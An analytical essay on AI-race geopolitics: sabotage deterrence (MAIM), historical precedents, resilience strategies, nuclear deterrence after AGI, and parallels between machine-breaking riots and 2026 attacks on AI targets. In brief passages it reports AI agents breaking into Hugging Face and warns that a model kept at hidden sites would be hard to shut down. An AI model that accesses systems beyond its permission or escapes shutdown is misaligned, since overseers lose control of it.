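The officials may have been comparing Iran's output with what it would have been without the attack, which nobody can observe. Both accounts could be right if Iran's output grew, but more slowly than planned. The sabotage did not end Iran's enrichment program. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, a cut roughly thirteen times the number it had replaced after the worm. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment again, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its plants.

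Stuxnet worked partly because Natanz had thousands of nearly identical machines under one kind of controller. AI chips belong to many companies that run them in different ways, and an owner who noticed an attack could switch its chips off. But months of delay may matter more in AI. If two countries are six months apart and both are moving fast, an 18-month setback to the leader would put the other ahead.

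Neither case is a good test of deterrence, because when a threat works there is no attack to study. Some governments may have given up nuclear plans partly because they feared a raid like the one on Osirak. The two cases do show that governments will carry out preventive sabotage, which supports the forecast in MAIM, and that their targets often respond by hiding and expanding the work.

### What the victim does next

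Israel and the United States took limited risks in these cases. Iraq was already at war with Iran in 1981 and could do little to Israel, though the UN Security Council condemned the raid. After Stuxnet, hackers working for Iranian companies with government ties disrupted the websites of American banks in what many analysts considered retaliation. Neither Iraq nor Iran could threaten its attacker's survival, whereas the United States and China can each destroy the other's cities.

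Chinese leaders considering an attack on American AI would have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. AI data centres also serve hospitals, banks and armed forces, so an attack that China meant to be narrow might look like the start of a general war.

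Hendrycks and Khoja argue that building superintelligence for dominance is itself aggression and can even count as an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defence. Rehman and colleagues think the threat would be "unilateral and coercive". A legal or moral justification would matter to other governments, but it would protect China only if the American president accepted it. Training a large model is now a normal commercial activity, unlike a missile strike on a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as governments grasp the danger, just as it changed on mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

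Uncertainty about the attacker could also lead the victim to punish the wrong country, although, as Hendrycks and Khoja observe, it does not weaken MAIM's threat. Russia, which has little chance of winning an AI race, might sabotage an American project, and Washington might blame China. An accident could have the same effect. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese AI company instead, Beijing could easily have mistaken the break-in for the second step on MAIM's escalation ladder.

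A crisis over Taiwan would make restraint harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to end in war. Once the two countries were fighting, an attack on data centres would no longer seem extraordinary.

### Does each side believe the threat?

Deterrence works only if the other side understands the threat in advance. China often issues "final warnings" that come to nothing, so American leaders might mistake a real threat for a bluff. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may see no reason to issue a threat until it is too late. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies will be more alert than this suggests, because spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it are part of their job.

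Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tried to estimate the overall chance that MAIM describes what will happen. He assumed that the United States would lead, and gave three probabilities:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
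| If so, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent, but the result is sensitive to small changes in them. If each estimate were 80 per cent, the chance would be 51 per cent, and if each were 50 per cent, it would be 13 per cent. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the last two are linked, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

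If Delaney is right about the first two claims, there is a 42 per cent chance that China attacks successfully enough to cause a long delay, and in two-fifths of those cases the United States does not back down. The chance of a confrontation in which neither nuclear power gives way, which MAIM is supposed to prevent, is therefore about 17 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that the race causes this danger, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce it. They are probably right that a government frightened enough to attack would do so even without a theory that recommended it. It is unclear whether preparing for sabotage makes leaders more careful or makes them think they would lose little by attacking. In Fearon's model, the less a declining state expects to lose by attacking, the more likely it is to attack.

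Delaney also distinguishes what will happen from what people should want. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some strikes on data centres to get one, but someone more afraid of nuclear war would not.

### Giving many governments a switch

MAIM leaves enforcement to whichever states are strong enough to attack. A variant called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would share enforcement among more countries. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few places, develop AI there and monitor how members used it. The plan resembles the Multinational AGI Consortium, but it borrows its fast decision-making from the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority in 1952.

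The organisation would punish a country that broke the rules by cutting off its access to the best models, and then to computing power. Members could also act together to shut down a site remotely. As an illustration, the proposal suggests requiring 30 per cent of them, or six countries in a group of twenty. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack a site, and the organisation would build its sites far from cities for this reason.

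Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States or China could veto even an inspection. With these switches, neither could veto a shutdown, so a great power would find it much harder to protect a secret project. But the same six countries could stop legitimate work to win a larger share of the chips, and every shutdown would interrupt services that other members relied on. Raising the threshold to half the members would make this blackmail harder, but a great power could then more easily block a shutdown with the votes of friendly countries. The switches would also need to work for the members and be secure against hackers, and Baker and colleagues did not find that level of security in 2025.

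The variant also tries to correct an unfairness in MAIM, which would preserve the existing distribution of AI power. It would set quotas for computing power based partly on population and need, so the United States would have to give up the most.

The plan relies on pressure from Europe to bring in the United States and China. France, Britain and other willing countries would form an early coalition and strengthen European nuclear forces against AI-assisted attack. They would also announce deliberately vague limits on AI development, which would apply to allies as well as rivals. Responses to a breach could rise from trade restrictions to missile strikes. A French strike on an American data centre seems very unlikely, and an American president would probably think so too, because European governments depend on the United States for much of their defence and on American companies for most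 of their AI.

The proposal assumes that a country with AGI would need more than three to five years to gain a decisive military advantage, because protecting nuclear forces is easier than disabling them. That would give Europe time to organise. It would also weaken the main reason for early sabotage, since a state that still had a secure nuclear force could risk waiting to see what its rival did with AGI.

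## Preparing to withstand a rival's AGI

MAIM can work only if AI projects stay vulnerable to sabotage. In their AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller instead recommend that the United States make its AI industry hard to disable and get better at countering new weapons a rival might develop with AI. An attack on American data centres would then achieve less, a Chinese breakthrough would be less frightening, and a president would have fewer reasons to act in a panic.

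The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller compare the race to shooting rapids, where a crew can steer a little but can't control the water's speed or see past the next boulder. Mueller thinks governments have limited influence over how fast AI advances. A country that led the race would also gain little if it stumbled into a ruinous war on the way. Frelinger and Mueller expect AI to transform some fields long before others, so the dangerous period could last much longer than people imagine.

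In Fearon's model of preventive war, one half of the strategy, protecting data centres, makes a Chinese attack on them less likely to succeed. The other half, countermeasures, reduces the shift in power that would tempt the United States to attack if China were ahead. With two evenly matched states and a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, countermeasures that held China's later chance of winning to 0.55 instead of 0.9 would remove the American reason to attack.

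### How missiles became safe enough to wait

In nuclear strategy, "riding out" an attack meant absorbing it before deciding how to respond. In the 1950s, neither superpower could count on being able to do this. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND reported in 1954 that a surprise attack could destroy most of the American bombers at overseas bases. The first Soviet long-range missiles stood on a handful of open launch pads and took hours to prepare. Each side therefore had a reason to launch early in a crisis and knew the other did too. General Curtis LeMay, who had built up the American bomber force, told a government adviser in 1957 that he would strike first if he saw Soviet bombers gathering for an attack.

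The first American submarine with nuclear missiles went on patrol in 1960, and the navy had 41 of them by 1967. The air force began putting missiles in hardened silos in 1962. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union also had hardened silos and missile submarines. Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, calls the result a "secure second strike", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Once both countries had it, neither could disarm the other by striking first, and a president could take time to find out whether a warning was real.

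The United States and the Soviet Union both needed to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack for either to feel safe. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because its long-range force was small and vulnerable. Later that year Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said that the balance would be more stable once each side was sure it could strike back. By the same logic, the United States should want China's nuclear forces to be able to survive an American attack, though few American politicians would say so publicly.

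The precedent is less encouraging about time, because the change took about a decade and the crises over Berlin and Cuba happened during it. In the 1970s, accurate missiles with several warheads threatened the silos again. If AGI is two years away, the United States will have to protect its AI much faster than it protected its missiles.

### What would survive an attack on AI

Spreading AI over many data centres is an imperfect substitute for having missile submarines, whose surviving missiles can destroy the attacker's cities. Surviving data centres only let the victim carry on working, so they reduce what the attacker gains without increasing the harm it suffers.

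The gain from an attack is mostly delay. If the victim's computing power doubles every year, losing a share f of it sets the victim back by

12 × log₂(1 / (1 − f)) months

Suppose that an attack destroys three data centres, and that all of the victim's data centres are the same size:

| Data centres before the attack | Computing power lost | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 24 months |
| 10 | 30% | 6 months |
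| 30 | 10% | 2 months |

An attacker six months behind would take the lead in the first case, catch up in the second and stay behind in the third. But the formula assumes that the victim can keep buying chips at the same pace. If the attack also stopped production at TSMC's factories in Taiwan, thirty data centres would offer much less protection.

Like submarines, countermeasures keep a country's forces able to fight back. Nobody knows which weapons AI will produce, so the armed forces would need to respond quickly to surprises. If China developed AI that could track submarines by sound, for example, the US Navy might need convincing decoys within months.

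### Denial, punishment and reassurance

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller had already classified the ways to avert an attack on a rival's AI project. A leader will attack only if they want to stop the project and believe that force will work with acceptable consequences. Most writers on AI focus on the leader's motive, whereas Mueller focuses on the decision to act.

| Approach | What the defender does |
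|---|---|
| Denial ("protect and preempt") | Intercepts attacks; hides, hardens or duplicates the targets; may destroy the attacker's weapons first |
| Punishment ("threaten and respond") | Threatens retaliation that would cost more than the attack could gain |
| Reassurance ("reassure and reward") | Offers openness or shared technology, so that peace looks better than attacking |

Denial has to cover many kinds of target, including chip factories, power lines, AI models and the people who build them. Concrete helps a data centre withstand a missile but doesn't stop a hacker or protect a researcher from assassination. An attacker can look for whatever the defender has left exposed. The defender also pays for protection in advance, whether or not anyone attacks.

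Mueller adds that denial works only if attacks are expensive, since a state has little reason not to try a cheap one. If a hacking operation costs $10 million and success is worth $10 billion to the attacker, it breaks even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding. Good security may never deter attempts like this, so backups and quick repairs matter as much as keeping attackers out. The "preempt" part of denial is more dangerous, because destroying a rival's weapons before it uses them could start the war that the Rideout strategy is meant to avoid.

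Punishment could be cheaper for the United States, which already pays for armed forces designed to fight China. Mueller doubts that retaliating only against the other side's AI industry would be enough. Secret sabotage is also hard to punish, because the victim may not know it has been attacked.

China may be easier to reassure than talk of a race suggests, because it might not want to attack at all. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy, in which Beijing would let American companies do the pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. Sabotaging those companies would destroy what China hoped to take. But security good enough to keep out Chinese spies would also remove one of Beijing's reasons to be patient.

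### A promise not to attack

Mazarr gives reassurance a larger part in a proposal called Resilient Equilibrium, which has four elements:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
2. The United States learns as much as it can about Chinese AI and builds systems to detect accidents, misuse and attacks.
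3. It keeps investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind.
4. It prepares society as a whole, with better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at running essential services when parts of them have failed.

Mazarr considers the fourth element the most important, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps. Scientists would still have to check an AI system's discoveries, and companies would still have to build factories to use them. If so, no single moment would give one country complete dominance. The more immediate dangers would be a home-made pathogen, a cyberattack on essential services or an out-of-control AI system. The two countries could not remedy these by bombing each other's data centres. He also objects that MAIM inverts Cold War deterrence by making the threat of a first strike permanent.

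India and Pakistan made a similar promise in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site, despite a war in 1999 and several days of missile and drone strikes in May 2025. Two differences weaken the parallel. An attack on a reactor, unlike one on a data centre, could spread radiation into the attacker's own country. India and Pakistan also tell each other where the sites are, whereas Mazarr wants the United States to hide some of its AI infrastructure.

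RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* examines a more demanding promise, to hold back from building AGI. In its model, two states first decide how closely to supervise their own AI industries. Then, in each round until AGI arrives, they choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove that it is complying. The threat of punishment also weakens as AGI approaches, because less time remains to carry it out.

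Mazarr's promise would be easier to check in some ways, since a missile strike is more visible than a secret training run. But it would come under similar pressure as AGI approached, because a government that believed its rival was weeks from permanent dominance would not care much about its reputation for keeping promises. The promise is therefore most useful if Mazarr is right that AGI will arrive gradually.

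### Would nuclear deterrence survive AGI?

A country can safely wait only if falling behind would not threaten its survival. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that countries with well-protected nuclear forces are in this position. That would change only if AGI made possible either a strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

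A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right. Even if there were only 1,000, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of success, they would all succeed just 37 per cent of the time. The attacker also could not rehearse the strike. AGI might run excellent simulations, but their results would depend on assumptions that nobody had tested in a real nuclear war.

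A cyberattack on the enemy's command system has the same weakness. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an attacker could not test such an attack without risking an accidental nuclear war, and some states can retaliate even after losing their command networks. The margin for error is also tiny. If China has about 600 warheads, as many outside estimates suggest, a strike that was 95 per cent effective would still leave it with 30 warheads.

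Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course at random and travel with decoys. A desperate state could also try to smuggle a small nuclear device past border guards, as drug smugglers do with large cargoes. If AI made it possible to track submarines in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines to Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

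Fearon concludes that AGI could make a country far richer without letting it conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. He compares an ordinary war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. In his 1995 model, nuclear deterrence keeps the rising state's later chance of conquest low, so its rival has less reason to attack now.

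The calculation with 1,000 steps assumes that the steps fail independently, but an AI system might find one software flaw that every launcher shared. Fearon recommends keeping nuclear command systems physically disconnected from other networks. That helps, but Stuxnet got into an Iranian plant whose control systems had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. Taking over a nuclear arsenal would be much harder than damaging one plant, though the arsenal's owner could not rule it out.

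Another objection concerns cost. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that escaping deterrence has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. Suppose each decoy submarine costs its owner $10 million and forces the other side to spend $50 million tracking it. The owner can keep up unless the other side outspends it by more than five to one, which a country with AGI might eventually do. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* similarly suggests that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical.

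The American economy is already roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, which counts against the argument from cost. However, the United States has never spent close to its full resources on disarming North Korea, which could also devastate Seoul with conventional missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would protect a country without comparable AI only for a while, and that the country could not improve its forces fast enough to make use of that time. Fearon's case therefore looks strongest in the first years after AGI, before the leader has built enough sensors and interceptors, and weaker if the leader stays far ahead for decades.

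None of this would restrain a leader who believed that deterrence was about to fail. Mueller argues that beliefs about AGI matter more than the facts, and the lack of a realistic test makes mistaken beliefs hard to correct. Neither an attacker nor its target can be confident about whether a disarming strike would work. A Chinese president who heard that American AI could find his submarines might put his missiles on hair-trigger alert. Fearon thinks a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first is a greater danger than a planned attack. China could reduce this fear by sending more submarines to sea, but the United States couldn't do that for it.

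Nuclear weapons also protect much less than a government might want them to. Fearon's claim covers a country's territory and its most vital interests. A rival with AGI could still take over export markets or break into civilian networks, and few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over lost exports. A government that cares mainly about its rank among the great powers might still be tempted to sabotage the country in the lead.

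### What resilience costs and what it leaves out

Protective measures slow down the country that takes them. If computing power doubles every year, keeping a tenth of it idle as a reserve delays progress by almost two months. That is about a third of the lead if, as Scher and colleagues think, a Chinese company would need six months to catch up if the United States paused. Duplicate power supplies, guards and tighter security would add to the delay. The people most worried about losing the race will therefore be the least willing to accept delays for the sake of resilience, although they also have the most valuable projects to protect.

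The preparations could also look like preparations for war. In the 1970s some American analysts cited the Soviet Union's shelters as evidence that it thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. The CIA concluded in 1978 that the shelters would not embolden Soviet leaders to risk such a war, but the suspicion persisted. China might similarly interpret hardened American data centres as a sign that the United States planned to attack and then survive the retaliation.

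Some measures deserve this suspicion more than others. A spare data centre helps the United States survive an attack without making China's weapons easier to destroy. AI that tracks Chinese missile submarines threatens them, even if the Pentagon calls it a countermeasure. If Washington wants the stability of the late 1960s, it should favour measures that help it survive an attack and be wary of those that threaten China's weapons.

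Another problem with hiding AI infrastructure is that a secret backup site looks just like a secret AGI project. Under a 1972 agreement, the superpowers could use satellites to count each other's missile submarines in the shipyard, even though they could not follow them at sea. A similar agreement for AI might require countries to declare how many chips they have while letting them keep the location of some secret. But chips are easy to move, so inspectors could not be sure they were not counting some twice.

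Resilience against a rival also does little about loss of control over AI. The Rideout strategy concentrates on conflict between states. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller set aside the possibility of AI starting a large war by itself, which he thought unlikely in the near term. Fearon, in his chapter for the same work, said he had no considered view on AI acting on its own. Mazarr, however, includes work on alignment and control in his fourth element. Some protective measures could make an accident worse. Keeping copies of a model at thirty hidden sites would help it survive a Chinese attack, but would also make it harder for its developers to shut down if it began to cause harm.

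### Accidents and the longer race

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience would matter even if nobody attacked. The pentathlon consists of five races: to develop AGI, to use AI in the economy, to dominate the world market for it, to apply it in the armed forces, and to avoid a large-scale disaster. Jackson expects frequent accidents along the way, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some failures are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly, because nobody can foresee every combination of faults. AI agents would add speed and unpredictable behaviour to such systems. Jackson cites a survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

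A country's success would then depend on AI's benefits minus the damage it caused. Suppose one country gets AGI now and gains 100 a year from it, but loses 40 of that to accidents. A second country gets AGI two years later and gains the same amount, but better preparation limits its losses to 20 a year. After t years, the first country has a net gain of 60t and the second 80(t − 2), so the second catches up at the end of the eighth year.

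That result depends on the benefits staying the same from year to year. If each country's benefits and losses grew by 20 per cent a year after it got AGI, the second country would never catch up. Its net gain in any year would be 80 ÷ 1.2², or about 56, for every 60 that the first country gained. The two-year delay outweighs the better preparation whenever growth exceeds about 15 per cent. Someone who expects AGI to cause explosive growth can therefore accept Jackson's claims about accidents and still prefer to sprint.

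Jackson wants individuals, companies, and local and national governments to prepare, and cites civil defence and the American response to the September 2001 attacks as models. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) likewise recommends making the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover the central goal of AI policy. Some shocks could come from AI working as intended. Jackson counts mass job losses among the harms, and warns that they could provoke a violent backlash like those that followed some earlier technological revolutions.

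## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

The backlash that Jackson fears has a precedent in England, where workers twice destroyed machines that threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the north, broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Farm labourers, mostly in the south and east, did the same in the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832. Both groups sent threatening letters in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd or Captain Swing.

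### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites around Nottingham were stocking makers, whose trade had used knitting frames for generations. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap stockings out of cut cloth, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and lowered pay. Their letters demanded decent wages, qualified operators and minimum standards of quality, according to *Kone, valta ja vastarinta*, an article in the Finnish newspaper Kansan Uutiset. "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes technology. NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) reports that David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, used the word this way when he dismissed the claim that AI will destroy jobs.

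The workers first appealed peacefully to their employers. They had few other legal options, because hardly any of them could vote and Parliament had banned collective bargaining in 1799 and 1800. Skai's *Η βίαιη αντίδραση στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη δεν είναι λουδιτισμός*, a commentary on a Greek news site, treats this ban as the main reason the workers turned to sabotage.

From 1811, groups of men broke into workshops around Nottingham at night and smashed knitting frames with hammers, often sparing those of employers who paid the customary rates. Historians usually put the losses there at about 1,000 frames in the first winter. In Yorkshire, croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked shearing frames, which did the same work but required less skill to operate. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power looms.

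The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected areas. In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The maximum penalty had been 14 years' transportation to a penal colony in Australia. In April about 150 men attacked a mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire, but the owner and a few guards fired on them from inside and fatally wounded two. Later that month Luddites shot and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall. A special court at York had 17 men hanged in January 1813.

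Raids resumed in the Midlands during the slump that followed the Napoleonic Wars. In June 1816 a gang destroyed more than 50 lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved his business to Devon, so the town lost its factory as well as the machines.

### Captain Swing

Before machines took over, farm labourers spent much of the winter beating grain out of its husks by hand. This threshing provided up to half of their winter income, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-powered one let him do the work of ten.

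The Captain Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents over two years. In the second half of 1830, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. They also burned farmhouses and drove out overseers of the poor, who handed out parish relief, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots: Workers and Threshing Machines in the 1830s* (2019). They usually demanded higher wages, often half a crown a day, and an end to the machines. Some also wanted the clergy to lower tithes, because farmers said they could not afford both tithes and higher wages. A few farmers took their own machines apart before a crowd arrived.

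Army units and mounted volunteers put down the riots. Courts tried nearly 2,000 people and passed 252 death sentences, of which only 19 were carried out. They also sentenced about 500 people to transportation and more than 600 to prison.

### Did the machines cause the riots?

In 1830 the harvest in the English countryside was poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium excited people. Caprettini and Voth tried to isolate the effect of threshing machines on rioting. They searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those recorded in official farm surveys, and compared the locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 per cent of the others.

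This gap could understate the machines' effect on rioting, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or overstate it, because some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. The researchers therefore needed something that influenced where farmers bought machines but had no other connection with rioting.

They chose soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and heavy clay in Britain held too much water for wheat to grow well. Allowing for population and other differences, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, then each machine caused

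0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots

That result is too large to take literally. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines recorded in the parishes would account for 3,800 riots, but only 3,000 took place. The margin of error runs from about three to nine and a half riots per machine, so the true figure could be much lower. The newspapers also missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these had an advertisement. If the records included one machine in nine, each actual machine would have added about 0.7 riots.

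The method also depends on soil having no other link to unrest. Parishes with light soil had been no more riotous than others before 1830, and they did not differ noticeably in population density or spending on the poor, so a long-standing difference is unlikely. But something new in 1830 could still have linked soil to unrest, such as a bad wheat harvest, which would have hurt the same parishes most. The study is strong evidence that the machines were an important cause, but it cannot show how many riots there would have been without them.

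Its findings on local conditions may be more useful for thinking about AI. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. A labourer near a town could leave to look for work, while one far away could do little but go hungry or protest. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method was too weak to use on half the parishes at a time.

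### Pay that lagged behind output

People who kept their jobs did not necessarily share in the gains from machinery. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares output per worker in Britain with real wages, which are wages adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent but real wages rose by only 12 per cent. From 1840 to 1900, real wages rose faster, by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent for output per worker. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845.

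In Allen's model, new technology made capital more valuable, so profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income to more than 40. Owners reinvested much of these profits. Wages began to keep up only after there was enough capital to go with the new technology, by which time a worker who had started work in 1800 was old or dead.

Other economic historians dispute the size of the gap:

| Estimate for 1780–1840 | Output per worker | Real wages |
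|---|---|---|
| Allen's main comparison | +46% | +12% |
| Crafts's recalculation of Allen's figures | +39% | +18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | – | +35% |
| Clark | – | +46.5% |

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, also distrusts the two most optimistic wage estimates, but he disagrees with Allen mainly about who received the gains. He calculates labour's share of national income by comparing wages with the prices of everything Britain produced instead of the prices of what workers bought. Cotton cloth and other exports were becoming much cheaper, so by this measure wages roughly kept pace with output. Labour's share rises slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44 per cent. Profits still grew as a share of income, but mostly at the expense of landowners' rents.

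Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of technology taking income from labour "must look elsewhere". His method is right for dividing up national income, but a family's anger is more likely to depend on the price of bread than on the price of exported cloth. Measured against Allen's index of living costs, which Crafts also uses, pay did lag for decades. National averages also hide the people who lost most. In 1817 Yorkshire's croppers counted 3,378 men in their trade, of whom 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only some.

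### What ended the unrest

Kansan Uutiset says fear of punishment ended the Luddite movement, but this only partly fits the timing in Nottingham. The first wave of attacks there died down in February 1812, a month before the death penalty for machine-breaking became law. By then several thousand soldiers had arrived, but many employers had also raised pay by about two shillings a week. In Yorkshire, where employers conceded much less, armed guards and the York hangings probably mattered more.

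Falling food prices also helped stop the raids. Wheat fell from about 126 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in 1812 to about 74 in 1814. When trade slumped in 1816, the raids resumed, even though the hangings at York were widely known. The Luddites failed to keep the machines out. Yorkshire had about 100 mechanical shears in 1806 and more than 1,400 by 1817.

The Swing rioters achieved more than the Luddites. During the riots, farmers in many villages agreed to raise wages and leave their machines idle. Some Norfolk magistrates recommended these concessions until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates to stop. Soldiers and mass arrests had stopped the open riots by the end of 1830, but secret arson continued for years. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. *Rage Against the Machines*, the 2017 working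 paper that preceded Caprettini and Voth's 2020 article, reported that farmers in riot areas were slower to adopt new technology for decades afterwards, and that inventors there took out fewer patents. The 2020 article leaves this finding out.

Political reform came too late to explain the calm. The Reform Act of June 1832 gave the vote to about one man in five and left out farm labourers, most of whom had to wait until 1884. The riots helped bring the act about. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that voters near the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. Parliament then made life harder for labourers with the Poor Law of 1834, which was meant to deny parish relief to people fit to work unless they entered a workhouse, where conditions were deliberately harsh. There were some protests in 1835 but no repeat of the Swing riots, perhaps because wheat had fallen to about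 39 shillings, its lowest price in decades.

Force seems to have ended each outbreak, but wages and the price of bread had more influence on whether another followed. A government that relied on soldiers alone would have had to keep them in the villages every winter.

### Attacks on AI in 2025 and 2026

Crowds have burned Waymo's driverless taxis in American cities, including several in Los Angeles in June 2025. Those fires came during protests about immigration raids, so they are weak evidence of anger about AI. Three attacks in 2026 had a closer connection to the industry:

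| Date | Target | What happened, according to the authorities | Known grievance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor | Someone fired 13 shots at the door | A note read "No data centers" |
| 10 April | Sam Altman's home, then OpenAI's offices, in San Francisco | A man set a gate alight with a petrol bomb and threatened to burn down the offices | Fear that AI will cause human extinction |
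| 21 June | Electricity substation serving a data centre in Mesa, Arizona | A homemade bomb went off as a man tried to attach it to a breaker | None made public |

Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district, which residents opposed because of the water and electricity it would use and the pollution they expected. Police had arrested nobody by late October, according to *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. The article also reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, studied the two April attacks and found that opposition to AI could become a motive for terrorism. The think tank found no link between the attackers and no wider campaign.

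The man accused of attacking Altman's home pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer said he was having a mental health crisis (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign against the rapid development of AI, condemned the attack (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged with*). The explosion in Mesa caused $148,000 of damage and severely burned the suspect, who is due to stand trial in March 2027 (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*). He has also pleaded not guilty.

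Threats are much more common than attacks. CNN examined more than 100 police reports about data centres and found about 70 cases of alleged threats, intimidation or planned assault, according to ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*. There were also more than ten bomb threats. One, a handwritten note at an Amazon building site in Virginia, made workers flee but turned out to be a hoax.

These notes and messages resemble the letters from Ned Ludd and Captain Swing, but the senders of those letters often lived near the recipients and wanted something the recipients could grant. In Tyrone Township, Michigan, officials received abuse from all over the country about a data centre that nobody was planning, according to Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*. The township already had a moratorium on such projects.

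The Mesa explosion looks most like machine-breaking, because the target was equipment. But none of the three attackers is known to have lost a job to AI, and the two recorded grievances are about a data centre and human extinction. The scale is also very different. England and Wales had about 14 million people in 1831 and the United States has about 340 million, so Americans would have to attack about 12,500 pieces of AI equipment in six months to match the Swing rioters' 514 machines in proportion to population.

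### If AGI took the jobs

The comparison would become more relevant if AI put large numbers of people out of work. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, and the riots came 44 years later. Farmers bought the machines one at a time, so labourers in one county could see what was happening in another. An AI company can release a new model to employers everywhere on the same day. Parliament made poor use of the time it had to respond, and governments would have far less time if Brundage's forecast for the end of 2027 were right.

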